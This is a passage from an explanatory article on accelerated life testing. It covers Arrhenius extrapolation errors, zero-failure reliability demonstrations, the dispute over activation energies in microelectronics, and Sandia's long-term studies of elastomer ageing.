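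Suppose again that two reactions cause the damage, with activation energies of 1.0 and 0.3 eV, and that the 1.0 eV reaction does 90% of it at 125°C. The apparent activation energy at that temperature is 0.93 eV. At 55°C the same reaction does only about 10% of the damage, and the apparent value is 0.37 eV. Engineers who test at 105°C and 125°C would estimate 0.88 eV and calculate an acceleration factor of 245 between 55°C and 125°C. The true factor is 58, so they would overestimate service life by a factor of more than four.

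When reactions run side by side, a straight line fitted to the hot tests always underestimates the rate of damage at lower temperatures, because the reaction with the lower activation energy takes over as the temperature falls. Thomas cites a study of parachute nylon in which the plot bends this way. When the reactions follow one another, the step with the higher activation energy limits the rate at low temperatures, so the product outlasts the prediction. Chemists can therefore tell which way a straight-line extrapolation will err from the arrangement of the steps alone. Escobar and Meeker advise modeling the important steps separately where engineers can observe them.

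### The choice of scale

Even with one failure mechanism and no threshold, engineers have to choose the scale on which the relation between stress and life is a straight line. Suppose a component lasts 100 hours at 200 volts and 10,000 hours at 100 volts, and customers will run it at 50 volts. Three simple formulas fit both test results exactly.

| The logarithm of life is a straight line in | Predicted life at 50 volts |
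|---|---|
| Voltage | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| Square root of voltage | 260,000 hours (30 years) |
| Logarithm of voltage (the inverse power law) | 1,000,000 hours (114 years) |

None of these is unusual. *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests* (2025) covers all three, along with polynomial curves, in a single method for planning tests.

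The three formulas are special cases of the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces a stress x with (x<sup>λ</sup> − 1)/λ. The scale is linear when λ = 1, is a square root when λ = 0.5, and approaches a logarithm as λ approaches 0. An analyst can vary λ continuously to see how the prediction changes.

Escobar and Meeker did this with a fatigue test of metal springs. The testers varied how far each cycle compressed the spring, the processing temperature, and the manufacturing method (old or new). When they stopped the test after 5 million cycles, every spring had failed at five of the twelve combinations of conditions, and none had failed at one other. The question was how many cycles it would take for 10% of springs made by the new method at 600°F to fail at a compression of 20 thousandths of an inch.

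The estimate was 900 million cycles with λ = 0 and 84 million with λ = 1. The model fitted the data best with λ close to 0, but the data alone could not rule out values near 1. The engineers' experience with similar materials also suggested a value near 0 and almost certainly below 1. Escobar and Meeker suggest that λ = 1 would be a cautious basis for design.

The target was 500 million cycles, which lies between the two estimates. Escobar and Meeker write that the springs would not meet it even under the optimistic analysis, presumably because the uncertainty around 900 million extends well below 500 million. That uncertainty is unsurprising, since the estimate required extrapolation in time as well as in stress, and 900 million cycles is 180 times as long as the test.

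### An extra term that reversed the prediction

Adding terms to a model usually improves its fit to the test data, but it can ruin the extrapolation. Escobar and Meeker describe a case related to a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs), in which engineers raised both temperature and current. In logarithmic form, Eyring's model for two stresses is

μ = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>,

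where μ is again the mean logarithm of life, x<sub>1</sub> is 11605/T and x<sub>2</sub> is the logarithm of the current. Engineers usually leave out the last term, the interaction between the two stresses, but the analysts included it because it improved the fit at high temperature and current. At the milder conditions of normal use, the fitted model then predicted a shorter life than in the test.

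A one-unit increase in x<sub>1</sub>, which means a cooler device, changes μ by β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>x<sub>2</sub>. This sum can be positive at every current in the test, so that the model correctly predicts longer life for cooler devices, but become negative at some lower current. The fitted surface has a saddle point at the current where the sum changes sign, and below that current the model predicts that cooler devices fail sooner.

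This prediction was obviously absurd, but a smaller interaction might have changed the estimated life by a factor of three without looking odd. The LED study also had a new failure mode at its harshest condition, 130°C and 40 milliamps. Engineers initially included those results and obtained physically impossible lifetimes for normal use.

Some interactions come only from the choice of variables. If the electric field across an insulator determines its life, and the field is voltage divided by thickness, then the effect of an extra volt depends on the thickness. A model that uses voltage and thickness will therefore have a strong interaction, which disappears when field replaces voltage. Warm air can hold more water vapour, so using vapour pressure instead of relative humidity can also introduce an interaction with temperature. Escobar and Meeker conclude that simple models "with the right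 shape" have generally been more useful than elaborate ones. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list both misunderstood interactions and needlessly complex analysis as pitfalls.

### Why the data seldom expose a wrong model

A wrong model may fit closely across the range of a test and still be badly wrong outside it. In the example of two parallel reactions, the apparent activation energy falls only from 0.93 eV at 125°C to 0.83 eV at 105°C. An analyst would have to detect that 0.10 eV change between two ovens, when the standard error in NIST's worked example was 0.076 eV for the whole range. A change too small to notice in such data is enough to make the estimated life at 55°C four times too long.

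Engineers can check the model by testing closer to use conditions, but few units fail there. In the earlier example of mechanisms A and B, with the same spread of lifetimes, running 100 units at 85°C for 5,000 hours (about seven months) would produce an average of 0.05 failures if A were the only mechanism and 0.09 if B existed too. Engineers would almost certainly see no failures in either case. At 55°C, 1,000 units running for a year would produce an average of 0.03 failures, even though B would cause half of them to fail by 7.4 years.

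Testers can slightly improve their chances of an accurate prediction by testing more units at mild stress levels than at harsh ones. Meeker and colleagues list testing equal numbers of units at every level as another pitfall. Some engineers would also limit how far they extrapolate. Escobar and Meeker quote R. A. Evans, who in 1991 accepted acceleration factors of about 10 but thought that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic".

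Large acceleration factors call for caution because they magnify errors in the activation energy. In the Arrhenius model, overstating the activation energy by 10% multiplies the estimated life by the acceleration factor raised to the power 0.1. The estimate is then 26% too high when the factor is 10 and 86% too high when it is 500. Evans's limit is still only a rule of thumb. It would exclude the factor of 77 that Analog Devices routinely uses, and even a small factor can give a wrong prediction if it is for the wrong failure mechanism.

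Measuring deterioration usually gives a better check than waiting for failures. Thomas describes a test of lithium-ion cells in which a cell counted as failed once its internal resistance had risen by 30%. Researchers fitted a model to cells stored at 40°C, 47.5°C and 55°C. It predicted an average life of just over six months at 55°C and 12.6 years at the use temperature of 30°C. In the model, the rise in resistance grows with the square root of time, which implies an increase of about 6% after six months at 30°C. The researchers also stored cells at 30°C, so they could compare that prediction with measurements even though none of those cells was near failure. This comparison tests the temperature part of the model at use conditions, but it cannot confirm that the square-root rule will hold for 12 years.

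### Claims based on no failures

When no unit fails, there is no line to check at all. Such results can still support a claim about reliability, and the calculation is simple if the test took place at use conditions. If a fraction R of all units would survive the required time, the chance that n randomly chosen units all survive is R<sup>n</sup>. With no failures, testers can claim a reliability of at least R with confidence

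C = 1 − R<sup>n</sup>.

Thomas gives the example of a test in which all 70 units survive. A product that was exactly 99% reliable would pass this test about half the time (0.99<sup>70</sup> = 0.495), so the result demonstrates 99% reliability with only 50% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same result demonstrates only 95.8% reliability, and demonstrating 99% would require 299 units without a failure.

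This method assumes that the sample is random and that the test would detect a failure, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of lifetimes. As a result, it supports a weaker claim. In a simulated example from Thomas, one of 30 units failed before the required 100 hours, which demonstrated 85.1% reliability with 95% confidence. When he used all 30 failure times and assumed an exponential distribution, the demonstrated reliability rose to 94.8%. The true reliability was 95.1%. The assumption helped because it was correct, as Thomas had generated the data from that distribution.

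Few projects can spare 70 units, let alone 299, so engineers sometimes test fewer units for longer. The calculation requires a Weibull distribution with a known shape parameter β. The chance that N units all survive to time t is then exp[−N(t/η)<sup>β</sup>], which stays the same as long as N × t<sup>β</sup> does. Replacing N* units tested for time t* with a smaller number N therefore requires a test time of

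t = t* × (N*/N)<sup>1/β</sup>.

Thomas describes a component at Sandia that had to work after 14 hours of stress from temperature cycling. Demonstrating 95.5% reliability with 50% confidence required testing 15 units for 14 hours without a failure, but the plan was to test only two units for longer. Engineers believed that the Weibull shape parameter, β, was 3.5 and used 2.0 to be cautious, which gave a test time of 14 × √7.5, or 38.3 hours. But if both units survive, the result provides no information about β, even though the reliability claim depends heavily on it.

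| True value of β | Reliability that two survivors of 38.3 hours demonstrate, at 50% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 88% |
| 2.0 | 95.5% |
| 3.5 | 99% |

Estimating β by experiment is hard. Thomas notes that even 30 complete failure times give a relative standard error of about 15%.

Engineers can then shorten the two-unit test by raising the stress. If life is proportional to S<sup>−γ</sup>, where S is the stress, they can divide the test time by the stress ratio raised to the power γ. Suppose they double the stress and assume that γ is 5. The test time falls from 38.3 hours to 1.2, so testing two units for little more than an hour each replaces testing 15 units for 14 hours each. If γ is really 3, each unit has experienced the equivalent of only 9.6 hours in service, less than the 14 it must survive. The two survivors would then demonstrate a reliability of about 48%, not 95.5%, even if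 β is exactly 2. Engineers could not detect the mistake from the test result, because both units survive in either case.

Such a test is also likely to miss defects that affect only some units. If 5% of units have a serious flaw, the chance that a sample contains no flawed units is 90% for a sample of two, 46% for 15 and 3% for 70. Testing the same units for longer or at higher stress does not change these odds.

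Thomas also describes a capacitor test plan that is less exposed to this problem. Engineers take six capacitors from each of 15 production lots and run each one for 20 hours at 3,600 volts, a total of 1,800 unit-hours. If none breaks down, they can say with 66% confidence that the chance of a breakdown in a one-hour exposure at that voltage is at most 0.0006. The calculation assumes only that the capacitors do not become less likely to fail as they age. It needs no acceleration factor, because the claim is about the same voltage as the test.

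Companies may still take a good test result as a reason to stop testing. In *Reliability Data Analysis Experiences*, Meeker (2016) cites General Electric, which ended accelerated tests of a new refrigerator compressor after a year without failures. A costly wave of failures in customers' homes followed. The usual defence of such decisions is a shortage of time. Evans argued in 1977 that engineers cannot justify an accelerated test merely because it is "the only game in town", and that they need either a physical model or evidence from experience.

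## The dispute over the Arrhenius model in electronics

Makers of electronic parts usually rely on the Arrhenius model for the physical basis that Evans demanded, but since about 1990 some reliability engineers have argued that it does not provide one. Pecht (1993) made this case at length in *The Influence of Temperature on Microelectronic Device Failure Mechanisms*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Edward Hakim, who received the report for the laboratory, had already asked in a published article whether the Arrhenius model was "erroneous".

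Critics and defenders often mean different things by "the Arrhenius model". Some engineers use a single activation energy for a whole device, while others use a separate one for each failure mechanism. Most of the critics' arguments are against using a single value, but a few also count against using separate values.

### One activation energy for a whole device

A chip can fail from corrosion, electromigration, breakdown of its insulating oxide and many other mechanisms. Pecht objects to describing them all with one activation energy, often a weighted average, or with one temperature factor per part, as in the US military handbook MIL-HDBK-217. He notes that the mechanisms' acceleration factors range from 6.5 to 503. Those are roughly the Arrhenius factors between 55°C and 125°C for activation energies of 0.3 and 1.0 eV, the values for mechanisms B and A in the earlier example.

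Using an average activation energy can even reverse the predicted effect of temperature. Suppose a designer assumes 0.7 eV for a device that fails from hot-carrier damage, for which Pecht lists −0.06 eV. The designer expects the device to last 77 times as long at 55°C as at 125°C, but with −0.06 eV the same formula gives a life about 30% shorter at 55°C. Pecht warns that such a designer will add cooling and unintentionally make the device less reliable.

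Pecht, Lall and Hakim (1995), in *Temperature as a Reliability Factor*, complain that design teams often lowered temperatures without fully understanding how much this added to cost, weight and size, or how much it improved reliability.

Published activation energies vary widely, even for a single mechanism. The table groups values that Pecht collected and adds the acceleration factors they imply between 55°C and 125°C.

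| Failure mechanism | Published activation energy (eV) | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion of metal | 0.3 to 0.81 | 6.5 to 150 |
| Electromigration in aluminium and its alloys | 0.24 to 2.56 | 4.4 to 8 million |
| Stress voiding | 0.4 to 1.4 | 12 to 6,000 |
| Ionic contamination | 0.6 to 1.4 | 42 to 6,000 |
| Gradual breakdown of the gate oxide | 0.3 to 2.1 | 6.5 to 470,000 |
| Growth of gold–aluminium compounds in wire bonds | 0.5 to 2.0 | 22 to 250,000 |
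| Hot-carrier damage | −0.06 | 0.69 |

Pecht concludes that with this much variation "the predicted reliability has little meaning". That is fair for anyone who picks a number from the table without knowing its source, but some of the spread has physical causes. Pecht's sources give 0.5 eV for electromigration in small-grained aluminium and about 1 eV in large-grained aluminium under a glass coating. Atoms move most easily along the boundaries between grains, and large grains leave fewer boundaries to follow. For sodium contamination in an oxide, Blish and Durrant give about 0.75 eV when sodium is plentiful and about 1.8 eV when it is scarce, because deep traps can hold a few ions but soon fill up if there are many. Engineers who measure the activation energy of their own product avoid much of this uncertainty.

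### How much 0.1 eV matters

Pecht also states that a change of 0.1 eV in the activation energy may change the predicted mean time between failures tenfold. Osterman (2001), in *We Still Have a Headache with Arrhenius*, puts the effect at more than thirtyfold at 60°C. Whether such figures are right depends on what the engineer is calculating. In the Arrhenius model,

life = A exp(E<sub>a</sub>/kT),

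where A is a constant for the product. If A is fixed, adding 0.1 eV multiplies life by exp(0.1 × 11605/T). That is 33 at 60°C, in agreement with Osterman, and it is 34 at 55°C and 18 at 125°C. An engineer who calculates a lifetime from published constants alone could therefore be wrong by even more than Pecht's factor of ten.

An accelerated test supplies a measured life at the test temperature, which greatly reduces the error. If the test is at 125°C, the formula must give the life measured there whatever activation energy the engineers assume, so adding 0.1 eV to that energy means dividing A by 18. The predicted life at 55°C rises by a factor of 34/18, about 1.9. The change would be tenfold only over a much wider gap, such as Pecht's full range of −55°C to 125°C, where the factor is about 11.

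A factor of 1.9 still matters to a manufacturer that offers a ten-year warranty. Published activation energies for the same mechanism often differ by far more than 0.1 eV. An error of 0.5 eV changes the conversion between 125°C and 55°C by a factor of 22.

### Failure mechanisms that heat can slow

An electron can cause hot-carrier damage only if it gains enough energy from the transistor's electric field before it collides with the silicon's vibrating atoms. At higher temperatures, the atoms vibrate more, so electrons collide with them sooner and fewer gain enough energy to cause damage.

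Pecht describes a "lucky electron" model of this process, in which an electron does damage only if it travels some distance d without a collision. The chance of this is proportional to exp(−d/λ), where λ is the average distance between collisions. If d is five times λ and heating shortens λ by 10%, the chance falls by about 43%. A modest change in temperature can therefore have a noticeable effect, but in one set of measurements that Pecht cites, on transistors 5 micrometres long, the damage was almost the same at 20°C and 100°C. Cooling increased the damage mainly below freezing, which weakens his warning about designers who cool their equipment too much.

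In stress voiding, heat makes the metal atoms more mobile but relaxes the tension that moves them. The tension builds up as the chip cools after manufacture, because aluminium shrinks by about 26 parts per million for each degree and silicon by only 3. In Blish and Durrant's model, the apparent activation energy at absolute temperature T is

E<sub>apparent</sub> = E<sub>a</sub> − nkT²/(T<sub>0</sub> − T),

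where T<sub>0</sub> is the temperature at which the metal has no tension and n measures how strongly tension speeds up the damage. With their constants (E<sub>a</sub> = 0.55 eV, n = 2.5 and T<sub>0</sub> = 300°C), the value changes as follows.

| Temperature | Apparent activation energy (eV) |
|---|---|
| 50°C | 0.46 |
| 100°C | 0.40 |
| 150°C | 0.29 |
| 200°C | 0.07 |
| 250°C | −0.63 |

Engineers who tested at 150°C and 200°C would calculate an activation energy of 0.20 eV and expect the part to last 5.5 times as long at 50°C as at 150°C, whereas the model gives a factor of 30. Their estimate is conservative, but it might lead them to reject a sound part.

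Pecht lists stress voiding among the mechanisms that get worse as temperature falls, but in one experiment he cites, this was true only above 180°C. Below that, failures increased with temperature. His range for operating equipment ends at 125°C, so cooling should still reduce these failures in service, and the reversal matters mainly for very hot tests. Voids in narrow lines can also disappear when the metal is heated and return when it cools, which can affect inspection.

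Corrosion can also be worse in a cool device. Pecht describes a sealed package in which moisture must condense before corrosion can start. The heat of a working chip keeps its surface dry, so most of the damage occurs while the device is off. In his calculations, a device can have the same 29-year life at any temperature from 40°C to 160°C, depending on how much of the time it is on. A single temperature factor would not account for this. An engineer can do so by entering the humidity at the chip's surface in Peck's formula and separately counting the hours when the device is off.

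### Where electromigration breaks a track

A test can reproduce electromigration and still break the metal somewhere it would not break in service. A void forms only where more atoms leave than arrive. In a uniform track at a uniform temperature, arriving atoms would replace all those that left. Damage therefore starts at irregularities, such as a structural defect, a change in grain size or a temperature gradient.

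Most electromigration tests are run at about 150°C or above, with far more current than in service. The current heats the track, and the surrounding material carries away the most heat at the ends, so the temperature changes most steeply near them. In aluminium at 200°C, a difference of 5°C changes the flow of atoms by more than 10%. Above about a million amperes per square centimetre, tracks tend to fail near the steepest temperature gradient. At lower currents, they tend to fail at more random points, where the metal is irregular. Pecht reports that failures in the field are typically of this second kind. The track that sheds heat best might therefore last longest in a high-current test, even if another with a better grain structure would last longer in service.

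The path that atoms take can also change with temperature. They move mainly along grain boundaries at moderate temperatures, but one study found that above about half the metal's melting point in kelvin, they moved mainly through the grains. For aluminium this is roughly 190°C, so a test at 150°C should not cause this change, but one at 250°C might. Pecht also cites electromigration calculations in which lifetimes formed accurate straight lines on an Arrhenius plot, although the slope varied with the test conditions. A straight line was therefore no evidence that the activation energy would be the same in service.

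Pecht concludes from this that lowering the steady temperature is not the way to reduce electromigration damage, but the conclusion does not follow. An irregularity determines where a void forms, but temperature still affects how quickly atoms leave that spot. Pecht's own equations for the flow of atoms include a diffusion rate that depends exponentially on temperature.

He goes further in his final chapter, stating that no failure mechanism depends on steady temperature between −55°C and 125°C. His own tables do not quite support this. They list one mechanism that depends mainly on steady temperature below 150°C, eight between 150°C and 400°C, and eleven above 400°C. He also notes that too few electromigration tests have been done below 125°C because they are so difficult. A mechanism too slow to observe may be harmless over a product's life, but its slowness does not show that temperature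 has no effect on it.

Pecht's tables provide a better argument against relying on steady heat alone. Below 150°C, six failure mechanisms depend mainly on repeated temperature changes, which an oven at constant temperature does not produce.

### Adding up the mechanisms

The main defence of the Arrhenius model is that engineers should apply it to one mechanism at a time. In JEDEC's *Failure Mechanisms and Models for Semiconductor Devices* (2016), usually known as JEP122, the semiconductor industry's standards body lists failure mechanisms with an activation energy or acceleration factor for each. Engineers convert each mechanism's failure rate separately and add the results:

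λ<sub>use</sub> = λ<sub>1</sub>/AF<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>/AF<sub>2</sub> + …,

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are the failure rates from the first and second mechanisms in the test. A guideline hosted by NASA likewise treats activation energy as a property of a given physical failure mechanism.

Suppose a device has a total failure rate of 1,000 per billion hours at 125°C, from three mechanisms whose failure rates stay constant over time.

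| Mechanism | Activation energy (eV) | Failures per billion hours at 125°C | Acceleration factor | Failures per billion hours at 55°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electromigration | 0.8 | 700 | 145 | 5 |
| Oxide defects | 0.3 | 250 | 6.5 | 39 |
| Hot-carrier damage | −0.06 | 50 | 0.69 | 73 |
| Total | | 1,000 | | 116 |

A single activation energy of 0.7 eV would give an estimate of 13 failures per billion hours at 55°C, about a ninth of the correct total. An average activation energy weighted by the number of test failures would be 0.63 eV, which would give an estimate of 20 failures. Both estimates are too low because the mechanism that causes 5% of the failures in the test causes more than 60% of failures in service.

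Chip makers use versions of this sum. Renesas' *Calculation of Semiconductor Failure Rates* gives a formula that combines several life tests and several mechanisms:

failure rate = Σ<sub>i</sub> [x<sub>i</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> (H<sub>j</sub> × AF<sub>ij</sub>)] × M × 10<sup>9</sup> / Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub>.

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the number of failures from mechanism i, H<sub>j</sub> is the total device-hours in test j, and AF<sub>ij</sub> is the acceleration factor for mechanism i in test j. M allows for the uncertainty from having few failures.

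This avoids the averaging that Pecht criticised, but someone must open the failed parts and identify the mechanism in each. A mechanism that caused no failures in the test has x<sub>i</sub> = 0 and adds nothing to the sum. In the example above, engineers who opened 20 failed devices would have a 36% chance of finding no hot-carrier damage and therefore omitting the most important mechanism in service.

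Several critics of the single value accept this narrower use. Osterman considers the Arrhenius equation well suited to corrosion, metal migration, void formation, dielectric breakdown and the growth of compounds between metals. Wilcoxon (2017) writes in the trade magazine *Electronics Cooling* that the approach can give reasonable predictions when engineers use it correctly and understand its assumptions. He includes electromigration among the mechanisms it probably suits, despite Pecht's objections.

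### Objections that remain

Treating mechanisms separately addresses the complaint about averages and can accommodate a negative activation energy. It also lets engineers use other formulas, such as Coffin–Manson for temperature cycling. But it still assumes that each mechanism works the same way in the test and in service. Pecht's evidence on electromigration sites and the reversal in stress voiding both count against that assumption. Blish and Durrant, who support the approach, similarly warn that a standard test track with simple bonding pads gives overly optimistic electromigration results compared with one fed through vias, the small vertical connections between metal layers in a real chip. How fast a via degrades can even depend on whether electrons flow up or down through it.

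Adding failure rates also assumes that the mechanisms are independent. Pecht gives examples where they are not. Metal that piles up through electromigration can break the chip's protective coating and lead to corrosion. Mechanical tension can create a void that narrows a track, which raises the local current density, and electromigration may then cause the track to fail. Testing each mechanism separately would not measure the life of a part in which one mechanism starts another.

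The activation energy may also be correct for a failure mechanism that hardly affects how long the device lasts. Wilcoxon cites a commercial memory device with an activation energy of 1.13 eV that researchers expected to work for 10 years at 85°C. By the Arrhenius formula, it would last about 1,000 years at 45°C and 280 years at 55°C. Wilcoxon's figures of 3,800 and 1,000 years match 35°C and 45°C instead. Something else would presumably break the device long before then, so the calculation is of little use for predicting its actual life.

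Osterman also points out that in finished products, the joints between a chip's package and the circuit board usually wear out before the packaged chip does, mainly from temperature cycling and vibration. An assembled board could not survive the tests that engineers use to estimate the reliability of the chips on it. Even a perfect estimate for every chip would therefore leave out many of the failures that customers see.

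Nelson's view that motor insulation data are suspect when they disagree with the Arrhenius line rests on experience. It is reasonable where engineers have tested the same kind of material many times and know what makes it fail. A chip maker that changes materials and dimensions every few years has much less of this experience. Pecht cites an argument that no failure mechanism stays dominant for long, because manufacturing processes keep changing. Engineers who always blamed the data could also miss a new mechanism, since a poor fit may be its first sign.

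A January 2026 article in *Electronics Cooling* shows how far the dispute has narrowed. It accepts the Arrhenius relation for one failure mode at a time and calls the design of accelerated life tests the relation's most practical use. It mainly objects that engineers concentrate on steady temperature when other thermal stresses do more damage. In one comparison it cites, a solder bump with a gradient of 0.29°C per micrometre had about a tenth of the life of a slightly hotter bump with a gradient of 0.11°C per micrometre. In another, an 80°C temperature swing shortened life by a factor of up to 3.7 with a poorly chosen solder, even though the device stayed within its steady-temperature limit.

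The article promotes a thermal pad made by Carbice, and its ranking of the stresses depends on a doubtful number. In its summary table, life falls by a factor of 1.2 for each 10°C above the maximum allowable temperature, but its text describes the usual factor of 2. Near 100°C, these factors correspond to activation energies of about 0.22 and 0.85 eV. With a factor of 2, a part running 20°C above the maximum would lose three-quarters of its life, about as much as the article attributes to severe temperature cycling. The article's examples are good evidence that temperature gradients and cycling need their own tests, but weaker evidence that steady temperature has become unimportant.

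### Hot-carrier damage in newer transistors

Recent work on hot carriers raises a harder problem for lists such as JEP122, because even the sign of the activation energy can depend on the transistor and its voltage. In 2000, Blish and Durrant gave only negative values, but they mentioned reports that the current used to predict hot-carrier damage had a positive activation energy when the supply voltage was below 2.5 volts. Many engineers came to believe that heat reduced the damage in long transistors and increased it in short ones, with the effect reversing at a gate length of roughly 100 to 180 nanometres.

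Tyaginov, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporation of Temperature Impact on Hot-Carrier Degradation into Compact Physics Model*, found that commercial transistors with a gate length of 28 nanometres lost more current when they were colder, although they should have aged faster when hot. The researchers applied four combinations of voltages at −123°C, −48°C and 27°C for up to 143 seconds, and averaged the results from 3,800 transistors in each condition. Losses were greater at colder temperatures for all four combinations.

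They attribute the damage to the breaking of bonds between silicon and hydrogen at the edge of the oxide. One very energetic electron can break such a bond, or several slower ones can strike it in turn and make it vibrate until it breaks. Heat reduces the damage because electrons lose more energy in collisions and because the bond stops vibrating sooner between strikes, after about 1.25 nanoseconds at 125°C compared with 1.5 at room temperature. But heat also helps a vibrating bond to break. The activation energy is positive if this effect outweighs the other two and negative if they outweigh it.

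These measurements stop at 27°C, so they do not show what happens in a chip running at 80°C. The test voltages, up to 2.0 volts, were also well above the normal 1.2 volts. *Predictive and Efficient Modeling of Hot Carrier Degradation*, from the Vienna University of Technology, describes 44-nanometre transistors that lost more current at 25°C than at 75°C when the stress was 1.8 or 2.0 volts. The difference in current loss between the two temperatures shrank as the voltage rose. Tyaginov and colleagues also mention reports that heat can either increase or reduce the damage in the same transistor, depending on the voltages applied.

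That dependence on voltage complicates accelerated testing. Multiplying separate factors for temperature and voltage works only if temperature has the same effect at every voltage. If it does not, an activation energy measured at high voltage may be wrong at the normal voltage, even for the same transistor and mechanism. Engineers would have to measure the effect of temperature at several voltages and include the interaction term in Eyring's model.

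Transistor temperature is also harder to know in newer designs. In *Impact of Self-heating on Performance and Reliability in FinFET and GAAFET Designs*, Chhabria and Sapatnekar calculated that logic gates heat themselves by an average of 12°C in a 7-nanometre design and 17°C in a 5-nanometre one, because their small three-dimensional transistors shed heat poorly. In their simulations, this heating accelerated the loss of circuit speed from hot carriers and a second ageing mechanism by up to 25% and 39%. Self-heating also changes the acceleration factor used to convert test time to service time. If a transistor runs 17°C hotter than its surroundings both in a 125°C oven and in 55°C service, the factor for 0.7 eV falls from 77 to about 53.

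## Laboratory ageing studies in which the mechanism changed

To check an extrapolation, engineers have to leave some samples under mild stress until they age, or examine the damage directly. Few studies do either, so most changes of mechanism are found at the highest stresses, where damage is fastest. The LED study mentioned earlier, which Escobar and Meeker describe, is an example. Engineers measured light output at six temperatures and two currents. A device counted as failed once its output fell to 60% of the initial value, but none fell that far during the test. The analysts therefore plotted each device's loss of light against the square root of time, fitted a straight line, and extended it to the 60% level. They used these projected failure times to estimate life at 20°C and 20 milliamps.

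The lifetime estimate excluded the results at 130°C and 40 milliamps, where the new failure mode had led to impossible lifetimes. It could still be wrong, because it depended on projected failures and on a model that nobody had checked over the years of service it was meant to predict.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories could better check extrapolations for rubber and plastics because they had kept some samples at room temperature for more than 23 years.

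### Rubber that ages only near its surface

Rubber seals and cable coverings deteriorate mainly by oxidation, in which oxygen from the air reacts with the polymer. Many rubbers harden as they oxidise and eventually crack. Gillen, Bernstein and Celina (2017), in *Prediction of Elastomer Lifetime*, explain why ageing rubber in an oven can change where this damage occurs.

Oxygen dissolves in rubber, reactions consume it, and more diffuses in from the surface to replace it. Heat speeds up the reactions much more than it speeds up the supply of oxygen. Between 80°C and 125°C, the rate at which one nitrile rubber consumed oxygen rose about 27-fold, while its permeability to oxygen rose only 2.6-fold. In a hot enough oven, the outer layers use up the oxygen before it can reach the middle, an effect called diffusion-limited oxidation.

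A simple formula gives the greatest thickness at which a sheet with air on both sides still ages almost evenly:

L<sub>90</sub> ≈ √(2pP/φ),

where p is the pressure of oxygen around the sheet, P is the rubber's permeability and φ is the rate at which each unit of volume consumes oxygen. At this thickness, total oxidation is 90% of what it would be if oxygen were plentiful throughout. For the nitrile rubber, the limit was 2.2 mm at 80°C and 0.7 mm at 125°C.

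The test sheets were about 2 mm thick, so they should have aged evenly at 80°C but not at 125°C. The researchers confirmed this by cutting through aged samples and measuring stiffness every 50 micrometres. At 80°C the rubber had hardened fairly evenly, whereas at 125°C the surfaces had hardened much more than the interior.

Whether this spoils a prediction depends on what the engineers measure. Elongation at break, how far a strip stretches before it snaps, was hardly affected because it depends on the hardened surface, where cracks start before running straight through the softer interior. Tensile strength depends on the whole cross-section, and the strength results from different ovens did not fit together at all.

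Sealing force also depends on the whole cross-section. In a test of a butyl rubber seal at 125°C, discs 14.7 mm across kept their force longer than discs 2 mm across, because oxygen could not reach the middle of the large ones. Extrapolating from the large discs' life at 125°C with the correct activation energy would overestimate service life. Fitting an activation energy to large discs aged at several temperatures would tend to underestimate service life, because the discs last too long at the highest temperatures, which makes the fitted line too flat.

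Uneven ageing is usually not a problem in normal service. Gillen and colleagues calculate that a rubber with a 70-year life consumes oxygen so slowly that pieces 6 to 38 mm thick would age evenly. Most accelerated tests last weeks or a few months, and a 2 mm sheet that deteriorates badly in that time may well have an under-aged interior. Using thinner samples reduces or removes the effect.

### Arrhenius lines that bend

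Even with plentiful oxygen, the chemistry may change as the temperature falls. Gillen and colleagues describe an O-ring made of EPDM, a synthetic rubber, that researchers aged at temperatures from 111°C to 155°C. Elongation, density, stiffness and sealing force all changed little at first and then deteriorated quickly. The times at which this happened fell on a straight Arrhenius line with an activation energy of 1.20 eV. Extending the line to 25°C gave a life of 55,000 years. On the 1/T scale, that extrapolation covers nearly three times the range of the data.

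The Sandia group checks the shape of the ageing curves for early signs that the mechanism has changed. If heat only speeds up the same chemistry, the whole curve of elongation against time at one temperature should match the curve at another once the time scale is stretched. For the nitrile rubber, curves from five temperatures between 64.5°C and 125°C matched very well.

For a cable insulation called Anaconda Durasheeth, the factors that aligned the late, steep part of the ageing curves imply an activation energy of about 1.3 eV, while the early part gave about 1.0 eV. An engineer who recorded only one failure time at each temperature would not have seen this difference.

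However, the activation energy can change even when the ageing curves match. *Review of Nuclear Power Plant Safety Cable Aging Studies* (Gillen and Bernstein, 2010) describes a chloroprene rubber (neoprene) cable jacket that Sandia began ageing in about January 1979. The curves matched closely at all eight temperatures from 131°C to 24°C, but the activation energy fell from 0.92 eV above 70°C to 0.74 eV below it.

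The researchers could see this only because they had kept samples in the laboratory at about 24°C and tested some after 19 years and others after 23.6 years. They would have predicted from the oven results alone that elongation would take 96 years to fall to 50% at that temperature. Including the room-temperature samples reduced the estimate to 36 years. The oldest samples had not yet reached 50%, so even the 36-year estimate assumes that the rest of the curve follows the shape measured in the ovens.

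Samples aged for 23 years are rare, so the Sandia group also measures how fast a material consumes oxygen. The researchers seal pieces in a container with a known amount of oxygen and later measure how much is left. This method can detect consumption so slow that the material would take 70 years or more to deteriorate. The researchers first check that oxygen consumption and elongation give the same activation energy at the higher oven temperatures. They then measure oxygen consumption down to temperatures at which elongation would take decades to change.

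The choice of which property to measure matters more than the sensitivity of the measurement. At about 145°C, the chloroprene jacket lost weight at nearly the same rate in air and in nitrogen, although oxygen caused almost all the loss of elongation. An activation energy calculated from weight loss would therefore not have described the oxidation that reduced elongation.

The table shows how the activation energy changed in several materials. The last column is calculated from the Arrhenius formula, assuming that the lower activation energy holds down to 25°C.

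| Material | Activation energy when hot (eV) | Activation energy when cooler (eV) | Change occurs near | Overestimate of life at 25°C if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroprene cable jacket | 0.92 | 0.74 | 70°C | Almost 3 times |
| Chlorosulfonated polyethylene cable jackets | 1.11 | 0.94 | 100°C | Almost 4 times |
| EPDM O-ring | 1.20 | 0.85 | 111°C | About 20 times |
| Nylon | 1.0 | 0.31 | 100°C | About 200 times |
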